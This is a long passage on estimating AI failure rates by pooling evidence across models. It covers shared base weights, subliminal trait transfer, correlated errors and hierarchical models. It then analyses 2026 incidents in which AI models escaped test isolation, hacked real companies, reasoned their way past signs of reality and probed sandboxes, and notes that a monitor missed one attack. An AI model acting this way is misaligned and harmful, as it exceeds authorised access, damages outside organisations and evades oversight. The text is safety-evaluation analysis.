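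A pass-or-fail measure can turn small differences into clusters, so Zhao and colleagues checked their result with a continuous measure, the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer. The two clusters remained, and a statistical test rejected a single peak. But these 80 models shared most of their starting weights, so the experiment only approximates 80 complete trainings, which could vary more.

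### What random seeds guarantee

Choosing seeds at random gives a developer about the best reason there is to judge systems exchangeable, because nobody can connect a seed number with a failure rate before training. The developer doesn't have to rely on an expert's opinion that the systems are similar, which is what people rely on when they judge two hospitals or two pumps exchangeable.

If n + 1 runs are exchangeable and no two have the same failure rate, the last is worse than all the others with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the population. With two earlier runs, that chance is one in three. Reducing it to 5% takes 19 earlier runs. The result does not limit how much worse the last run may be. In the 1986 experiment, the worst program failed about four times as often as the second worst and 100 times as often as the median.

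The rule also requires that nobody has picked the run because of its results. Suppose a developer trains ten models that each fail 1% of the time, tests each on 300 trials and releases the one with the fewest failures. The released model will have no failures in testing about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a model chosen in advance. The ten runs are exchangeable, but the released model is not a random member of the group, so its test record makes it look safer than it is.

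Choosing seeds fairly doesn't guarantee that the failure rates will be close together or that their distribution will have one peak. Suppose a recipe produces models with a failure rate of 0.1% nine times out of ten and 5% the rest of the time. A developer who retrains it five times has a 59% chance of never seeing a bad run. If none of the runs is bad, the five failure rates will look almost identical, and a hierarchical model will pool them almost completely. The developer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

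An analyst who knew the exact mean and variance of this population could still misestimate a new run's failure rate by assuming the usual beta distribution. The next table compares the estimates after 100 trials using the true two-cluster population and using a beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

| Failures in 100 trials | Estimate with two clusters | Estimate with a beta population |
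|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.28% | 0.92% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The beta estimate is more than three times what it should be after one failure and only half what it should be after two or three. A single failure most likely comes from a good model that had bad luck, but two are more likely to come from a bad model. The beta distribution cannot represent this sharp change because it spreads its probability over all the rates in between, which no model has. A mixture prior like those used in basket trials would work better here, but only an analyst who suspected a second cluster would think to use one.

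### Models that share base weights

McCoy's 100 versions of BERT show that models with the same base weights can still differ greatly on unusual inputs. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) examines whether a base model that does badly after fine-tuning for one task will also do badly after fine-tuning for another. Li, Sarna and Lin work for insurers, which could face many claims at once if one flawed base model caused failures in many products.

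They fine-tuned eight image models on each of four image collections, and eight language models on each of four sets of texts. For every pair of tasks, they then calculated the correlation between error rates across the base models. Image models that made more errors on one collection tended to make more on the others. For example, two versions of a model called VGG made fewer errors on every collection than two versions of one called ResNet. The language models' error rates were correlated across the three tasks that involved sentiment or emotion, but less correlated with their error rates on sorting news articles by topic.

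This supports including the base weights as a level in the nested model, but it is weak evidence of how large their effect should be. Each correlation was computed from only eight base models, so a correlation of 0.8, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96. The fine-tuning was also light. For images, Li and colleagues trained a small new layer on the existing model, and for text they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. More extensive fine-tuning might leave the fine-tuned models with less in common. General error rates on these tasks also don't show whether a rare dangerous behavior would follow the same pattern.

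In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-authors described a stranger effect of shared weights, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed everything but the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The trait passed between models mainly when teacher and student had the same base model. Cloud and co-authors also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

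A shared base can therefore make models alike in ways that inspecting their fine-tuning data would miss. Suppose model B has a dangerous tendency, and model A's developer trains A on B's outputs after filtering out everything suspicious. If A and B have the same base, A may acquire the tendency anyway. B's failure records would then be stronger evidence about A than one would conclude from the filtered data.

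How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, usually with six data sets per animal, and with 10,000 lists of numbers in each set. The effect depended on the rank of the LoRA addition, which determines its number of parameters. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They also found it in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

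The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may overstate their finding. Cloud and co-authors also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their results do show that a shared base is not enough to pass on a trait, so an analyst who wants to use B's record as evidence about A should also note how each model was fine-tuned.

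In this experiment, the seed used to generate the teacher's numbers influenced the result much more than the seed used to train the student. Students trained on the same numbers therefore form a group within the larger population, and ten of them would provide less evidence about a student trained on new numbers than ten students trained on separate data sets would.

The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, had an even larger effect. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After fine-tuning at rank 32 with the standard Qwen prompt, it named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in only 12.9% with no prompt. In the most extreme case, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student at rank 8 with a prompt saying that it was ChatGPT. It then named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% under the Qwen prompt. A tester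 who asked this model 100 independent questions under the Qwen prompt would have a 40% chance of never seeing the trait.

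## Errors that AI models share

Most leading models are too expensive to train repeatedly. However, many released models have answered the same test questions, and researchers have compared their answers to measure how often models make the same mistakes.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three sets of data:

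- the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models;
- the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford University;
- the scores that 20 models gave to 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers took the questions that both models got wrong and calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This avoids treating two accurate models as alike just because both are usually right. The résumés had no answer key, so the researchers scored 450 of the pairings by hand and correlated the models' deviations from those scores.

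On Hugging Face, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if models had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, where every question has four options, the figures were 60% and 33%. On the résumés, the correlation was about 0.65. Kim and colleagues also used regression to estimate how features of a pair affect its agreement, and the table gives the results in percentage points.

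| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | Not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, still give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both miss, 27 points above chance. Sharing both company and architecture adds 14 points. About two thirds of the excess agreement between related models therefore also occurs between unrelated ones. On HELM, accuracy matters much more than company, and on the résumés the effect of company is too small to distinguish from zero.

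These figures don't measure the effect of shared base weights, because two models can have the same architecture but different weights. The regression for Hugging Face treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, although they come from 349 models, so its standard errors are probably too small.

Part of the effect of accuracy may come from faults in the tests. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. If this happens for 2% of questions, those questions account for about a fifth of the recorded errors of a model that scores 90%, but only a twentieth for a model that scores 60%. Kim and colleagues mention another possibility, that accurate models prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one.

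### Correcting for accuracy and for tempting answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is what that probability would be if the models kept their accuracies but answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, c_exp is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.653. If they agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28. As with Cohen's κ, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

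Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. This supports the earlier finding, but both studies took models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results are not independent.

A wrong option that every model tends to choose also raises CAPA, because the measure assumes that errors would otherwise spread evenly across the wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models, including more recent ones, each question from ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each question's wrong answers.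 Pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, and the excess was about 14% of the largest possible. That figure is not comparable with the 42% and 60% above, because it also takes account of questions that only one of the two models got wrong.

Models also share errors within particular subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too,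 and the paper cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between their errors.

### Similar failures and similar failure rates

An analyst needs a different figure from these to pool failure rates. Suppose three models, F, G and H, answer the same four questions.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | 25% |
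| G | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | 75% |
| H | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | 25% |

G fails on the only question that F fails on, but G's failure rate is three times F's. F and H have the same failure rate but fail on different questions. The correlation between errors is 0.33 for F and G and −0.33 for F and H. So H's record gives a better estimate of how often F fails, even though G's record better predicts which question F will fail on.

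A hierarchical model needs the between-system variance, which cannot be calculated from error correlations alone. The leaderboards contain every model's accuracy, so someone could use them to estimate how much accuracy varies within and between families, but Kim and colleagues instead used accuracy to explain agreement between models.

Correlated errors are more useful for choosing tests. If unrelated models show most of the excess agreement found between related ones, model A is worth testing on prompts that caused failures in other developers' models, not only on those that caused failures in B and C.

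Shared errors can also distort failure records when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that grader models overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a developer uses its own model to count its other models' failures, the counts may be too low for all of them, and pooling the counts would not reveal the error.

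### The effective number of systems

Correlation reduces the amount of information in a group of results. If n results have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r, their average is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. Kaur's correction for clusters of paraphrased prompts uses the same formula. For ten models with r = 0.5, it gives 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models never raises the number above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

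The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, and using the average correlation instead can be misleading. Suppose nine of ten models are copies of one another and the tenth is independent of them. The average correlation is 0.8, so the formula gives 1.2, but counting the nine copies as one system leaves two independent systems.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer that most of 100 people gave counted as correct. Over 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas that of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

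The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so Kohli checked the result with a method that does not assume they are equal. This method divides the number of models by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, and it also gives about 2.2. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because in the example of ten models where nine are identical, the second method gives 1.1, which is even further below the true value of 2 than the first method's estimate.

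Sharing a developer made little difference in this test. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three highest correlations were all between models from different developers. There were only two same-developer pairs, too few for a reliable comparison. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which compares numerical estimates from 15 small models, also found no clear difference between models of the same family and others.

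An effective number is meaningful only if the reader knows which correlation was used to calculate it. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models provide about 1.6 independent evaluations, using a correlation of 0.52 between their answers. But this method would count five perfect models as one, because they would always give the same answers. Using the correlation between errors, as Kohli did, avoids that problem.

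Neither number can be used to work out how many independent failure rates an analyst has. In that calculation, r is the correlation between the models' failure rates, such as the 0.8 for systems with the same base weights in the nested model. The correlation between errors matters when an analyst pools results from several models that took the same test. If B and C answered the same 300 prompts and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, their 600 trials would count as about 432 independent ones. An unlucky choice of prompts would affect both models, so testing the second model on the same prompts adds less information than testing it on 300 new ones would.

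### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed hierarchical models for test results, but most of them pool across questions or tasks and not across AI models. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, use a beta-binomial model. If AI model i gives Yᵢⱼ correct answers to the Nⱼ questions in task j, then

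Yᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(Nⱼ, θᵢⱼ) and θᵢⱼ ~ Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ).

Each AI model has its own α and β, with independent priors. Its success rates on different tasks are therefore exchangeable, and the estimate for a short task draws on results from longer ones. One AI model's results do not affect the estimates for another, so the analysis does not pool data between models or account for their lineage.

Their simulated example shows how much a prior can contribute. Two models have the same true success rate of 50% on two large tasks, but on a task with only 200 questions, model 2 has a rate of 52.5% and model 1 has a rate of 50%. Resampling the test data does not show which model is better on average, while the hierarchical model correctly favors model 2. However, the priors carry as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and are centered on 50% for model 1 and 52.5% for model 2, so they favored model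 2 before the test. If both models had the prior centered on 50%, the estimated difference in average success would be only about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

HiBayES, a project of the UK AI Security Institute, pools data across AI models. Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Their statistical model draws each AI model's overall level, measured in log-odds of success, from a common distribution. It then draws the AI model's level in each subject (coding or reasoning) around its overall level, and its level on each benchmark around its level in that benchmark's subject. The two AI models are therefore exchangeable, as are the subjects within each model and the benchmarks within each subject.

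With only two AI models, the prior largely determines the estimated variance between them. Luettgau and colleagues put 95% of the prior probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about five percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. They used 257 to 3,498 questions per benchmark, enough to outweigh the prior in most of the estimates. In a test of 20 questions, the same prior would pull the estimates for two models from rival developers strongly toward each other.

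Another of their examples covers four AI models on GAIA, a test of 165 tasks for AI agents. The statistical model treats the AI models as exchangeable and gives each task its own effect, drawn from a common distribution. Three of the AI models come from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but the statistical model has no term for the developer. On most tasks, the AI models either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, so repeating a task adds little information. Ten attempts at a task with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent attempts.

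More recent proposals also focus on the tests. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts with similar content because they are not independent. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) separate the randomness of repeated attempts from differences between tasks.

| Proposal | Units it treats as exchangeable | Does it pool across AI models? | Does lineage enter? |
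|---|---|---|---|
| Longjohn and colleagues | Tasks within an AI model | No | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues, four benchmarks | AI models, subjects within them, benchmarks within subjects | Yes | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues, GAIA | AI models and tasks | Yes | No |
| Llewellyn and Gray | Prompts within clusters | No | No |
| Milletarì and Kundu | Attempts within instances, instances within scenarios | No | No |

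Terms for the developer and the base weights would be easy to add in HiBayES, but their variances would be as hard to estimate as in the nested model. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* describes hierarchical models as largely absent from AI evaluation, although they are well established in other sciences.

### Selected models, hidden lineage and rare failures

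The models in these studies are not a random sample. Kim and colleagues started from the 500 most accurate of 2,041 models on Hugging Face and took at most five from any individual who had fine-tuned other people's models. Developers also may never release a model that does badly in safety tests. Failure rates therefore probably vary less among released models than among all trained models. An analyst who estimated the between-system variance from released models would then rely too heavily on other models' data when estimating the failure rate of a model still in testing.

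Developers often don't disclose a model's lineage. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, both got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two. If the models do share an origin, they were wrongly coded as unrelated in the regression, and such errors make the effect of lineage look smaller than it is.

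An analyst who lacks information about the models' lineage could partly replace it with a covariate measured from their outputs. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' texts compress together than separately. This reflects the patterns the texts have in common. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, they found that pairs with less in common shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22, so the measure is a weak substitute for knowing how developers made the models.

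Benchmark errors may also be a poor guide to rare dangerous failures. None of the studies of shared errors measured dangerous behavior, which may depend more on each developer's safety training than on what models learn from public text. Even if the underlying relationship between two models were the same for both kinds of failure, their rare failures would be less correlated than their common ones. For example, if each model fails on a prompt when a hidden difficulty score passes a threshold, and the two models' scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between their failures falls as the threshold rises and failures become rarer.

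| Failure rate of each model | Chance that one fails if the other fails on the same prompt | Correlation between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52% | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.05 |

An analyst who applied the correlation of 0.32 to the rare failures would expect the models to fail together about six times as often as they do. But treating a correlation of 0.05 as negligible would underestimate joint failures, because when one model fails on a prompt, the other is still about 50 times as likely as usual to fail on it.

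## The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the models from the internet, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out and took the test answers from Hugging Face. Other developers then had to decide, as the owners of model A did, how strongly this failure was evidence against their own models.

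Anthropic responded to the disclosure two days later by starting a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

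OpenAI's failure was therefore a useful warning about Claude, even though OpenAI's models broke through the isolation and Claude used a connection that someone had left open by mistake.

### A vendor that four developers shared

All of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. In its July post, Anthropic named Irregular, a security-testing company, as the vendor that built the exercises. In its September reassessment, it attributed all four incidents to one evaluation partner.

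Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case on July 29. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain name matched the name of the fictional target. Martin (2026) reports that Meta also confirmed Irregular's involvement in a case of its own. Irregular told Martin that all three cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

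Google gave its account on September 18. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, mistook them for authorized targets, and stopped once it determined that they were real. Irregular confirmed in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that the same security issues had led to this case.

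| Developer of the models | Who ran or built the test | Internet access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Models broke the isolation | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Open by mistake | Four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at one website |
| Meta | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-in at an outside service |
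| Google | Irregular | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute | Open by design | 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs |

The link to Irregular is well supported because the vendor and its clients agree on it, but it does not cover the first and last rows of the table. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) also slightly overstates the similarity of the vendor's cases by describing them as one incident from May. Anthropic's cases began in January and involved several exercises with different fictional scenarios. The same kind of error recurred for months, and it did not give every model the same opportunity to do harm.

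### How a shared environment can look like a shared disposition

Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, while one misconfigured environment is a story about managing suppliers. To see why the difference matters for pooling, write the rate of incidents per run as

o × r × c,

where o is the share of runs with an open connection, r is the chance that a model in such a run comes across a real outside system, and c is the chance that it then attacks. The vendor determines o, and only c is purely a matter of the model's disposition.

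Suppose developers P and Q have equally reckless models, with r × c equal to 1%. P runs 40% of its tests in the faulty environment and Q runs 2%. In 10,000 runs each, P can expect 40 incidents and Q can expect 2. An analyst who grouped the records by developer would conclude that P's models are 20 times as dangerous as Q's. If P had tested one set of base weights mostly with this vendor and another mostly in-house, an analyst who grouped the records by base weights would wrongly blame the first set. P might then retrain its models, which would change nothing, when it should have closed the connection.

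The vendor therefore belongs in the model as a covariate that cuts across developers, like the test environments discussed earlier. It cannot fully explain the incidents, because an open connection made them possible but the models still had to attack. A sealed environment keeps the count at zero even if c is high. A developer that cites years of clean tests in sealed environments has therefore shown that the seals worked, but little about how its models would behave without them.

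The total number of runs doesn't determine c either. The models attacked in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But if they came across real outside systems in only 60 of those runs, they attacked in 10% of the runs where they could.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* compares seven models from different developers on the same cybersecurity challenges. The models completed 122 runs in total, with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs.

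If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same rate and the runs were independent, a split at least this unfavorable to Mythos 5 would have a probability of about 2%. The evidence that the two models differ is weaker than that figure implies, because the runs were not independent and some had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and OpenAI reports that its own model reused a credential left by another developer's agent. Comparing 17 actions with 2 would exaggerate the difference further, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

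### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation. In its September reassessment, Anthropic calls these faults biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, meaning that a model pursues a narrow task even when this could cause harm.

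The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which released harmful software to the public during its run. Its written reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Adding stronger signs of reality to the transcript changed the model's writing without changing its actions. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

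Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, it acted against the target 69% of the time. This fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with a more forceful note from the operator. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this, and the model went on to enter an outsider's systems.

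An unreleased research model, the most recent of the three in the July report, stopped on its own after recognizing a real company. Anthropic cautiously noted that this fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better. Anthropic later replayed the model from that point, for up to ten actions per replay, and it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The 5.5% figure is more reassuring if stretches of the same run are independent than if they have the kind of dependence that de Finetti's theorem describes. If each stretch of ten actions has an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model will stop within 20 stretches about 68% of the time. If instead 5.5% of runs always stop and the rest never do, the chance stays at 5.5% however long the run continues. Anthropic raises both possibilities and is unsure which is more likely.

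Google said it did not consider Gemini's behavior misalignment, and pointed out that the model stopped. Google may be right, but Anthropic took a similar view in July, partly because one of its own models had stopped, and changed its mind after running experiments.

### The same decisions with nine models

Anthropic then tested how other Claude models would have acted in the same situations. It took the transcripts of the three July incidents, cut each one just before the model took a harmful step, and had nine models produce the next turn. The table gives four of the results, each showing how often the model decided not to proceed. The figures are read from Anthropic's charts.

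| Transcript | Model that produced it | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 80% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model | Near 0% | About 25% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | About 48% | About 48% | 82% |

On the Mythos 5 transcript, the nine models held back between 23% and 100% of the time. Opus 5 tied for the highest rate there but almost never held back on the research model's transcript, where the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. So the newer models were not consistently safer, and a trend across versions would have poorly predicted Opus 5's behavior on the research model's transcript.

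The results also show that a single failure rate per model can hide differences between situations. Averaged over the three transcripts, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both hold back about half the time. But Opus 5 would be a much better choice than Opus 4.8 in situations like the first transcript, and a much worse one in situations like the second. A statistical model with one effect for each AI model and one for each transcript would miss this, because the difference between the two AI models changes sign between transcripts.

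Anthropic warns that replays may not reliably show what a model would do. Each model had to continue from another model's actions, and in this experiment it produced only one turn. A model that held back might have attacked a few turns later, or might never have reached that point on its own. Anthropic also relied on AI models to classify much of the output in its investigation.

The choice of transcripts creates another bias, which favors models that did not cause the incidents. Suppose two models are equally reckless. Each goes ahead 90% of the time in half of all situations and 10% of the time in the other half, and the risky situations for one are unrelated to those for the other. If researchers replay a situation in which the first model went ahead, the first will go ahead again 82% of the time and the second 50%. In Anthropic's experiment, each model that caused an incident had the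 lowest or nearly the lowest rate of holding back on its own transcript. Mythos 5 held back 23% of the time on its own transcript but 38% of the time on the research model's, where it held back more often than at least five of the others.

### Simulated tests from the beginning

Anthropic also built two simulated tests that each model ran from the beginning, rather than continuing from another model's actions. One was a hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. The other gave the model coding tasks that it could not finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works.

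| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the hacking exercise, the seven models other than Mythos 5 seem suitable for pooling. Their rates average 26%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Moment matching turns these results into a prior equivalent to about 28 runs. If Mythos 5 then took a severely harmful action in 8 of its first 10 runs, the pooled estimate would be 41%, half the rate that Anthropic found in 150 runs. An analyst who knew only the Mythos 5 result would greatly overestimate the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A prior with a vague component, like those used in clinical trials, would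 reduce both errors.

Mythos 5 does not stand out in the coding tasks. Anthropic describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 tried more often in Anthropic's own results. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two columns is only 0.22, and without Mythos 5 it is slightly negative. Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these results do not suggest a single trait of recklessness that one test could measure. Anthropic also modeled the hacking exercise partly on incidents involving Mythos 5, so the selection that affects the replays may make that model look worse here too.

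Anthropic advises against taking the absolute rates literally. An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in ordinary use. Details of the auditor could also change how the models rank. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. A model might be more careful in a real system, though Mythos 5 was not in the incident that led to the tests.

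A third simulation recreated a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, so it is the most direct check on whether OpenAI's failure applies to Claude. None of the eight models in the table attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating attacked in 38% of runs. The margin of error on that figure suggests about 50 runs. If each of the eight models had as many, zero attacks would only show with 95% confidence that a model's attack rate is below about 6%. Pooling all eight completely would lower that limit to about 0.7%, but the difference between Mythos 5 and the others in the hacking exercise is a good reason not to do so.

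The deliberately trained model also shows how much later training can change behavior in a model of the same line. Mythos 5 is a smaller example. Anthropic trained two versions of it, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and released the version without them. In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from an intermediate checkpoint with a broader set of these exercises. The resulting model scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

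Anthropic knew before the release that Mythos 5 had been trained differently, so it did not have to treat the model as an unexplained bad draw from a population of Claude models. The later experiment suggests that the difference in training affects at least one of the faults. An outsider who knew only the models' names and dates could have judged them exchangeable, but would have needed a large between-system variance to allow for a model like Mythos 5. However, Anthropic has not found a definite root cause, so differences in this kind of training may explain only part of the gap.

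### Incidents turn up where people look

Developers found most of these incidents only after someone had a reason to search. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts afterward, and its monitoring had largely missed tests built by outside vendors. The first two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. On August 7, Martin reported that Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem. A count made that day would have included three developers, and Google became the fourth six weeks later.

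If a developer's models cause λ incidents per run over T runs, the expected number of reported incidents is

λ × T × s × d,

where s is the share of runs that someone searches and d is the chance that the search recognizes an incident. Suppose two developers each have 20 real incidents. One searches every transcript and the other a random 5%, and both searches catch 90% of the incidents they cover. The first developer will report about 18. The second will report about one, and has a 40% chance of reporting none. A hierarchical model that used the raw counts would take this for a large difference between the developers' models, and the developer that searched harder would look worse.

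The chance of detecting a failure can also depend on the model. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In Opus 4.7's attack, it flagged about half of the actions even with the reasoning included. A developer that relied on this monitor would probably miss the incident that Anthropic considers the most worrying. Biased reasoning can therefore raise a model's failure rate while lowering the number of failures that appear in its record.

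After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The result is reassuring about the number of serious cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the count is complete, because finding four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic could better estimate the search's detection rate by planting many realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

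ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that Transluce, an AI research lab, found traces of apparent hacking attempts on a Canadian government website in May and June. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had linked to the company. Outside researchers can find only behavior that leaves traces they can see, and they may not be able to tell whose model was responsible. Their findings cannot simply be added to a developer's own count, because the two searches cover different runs and have different chances of finding an incident.

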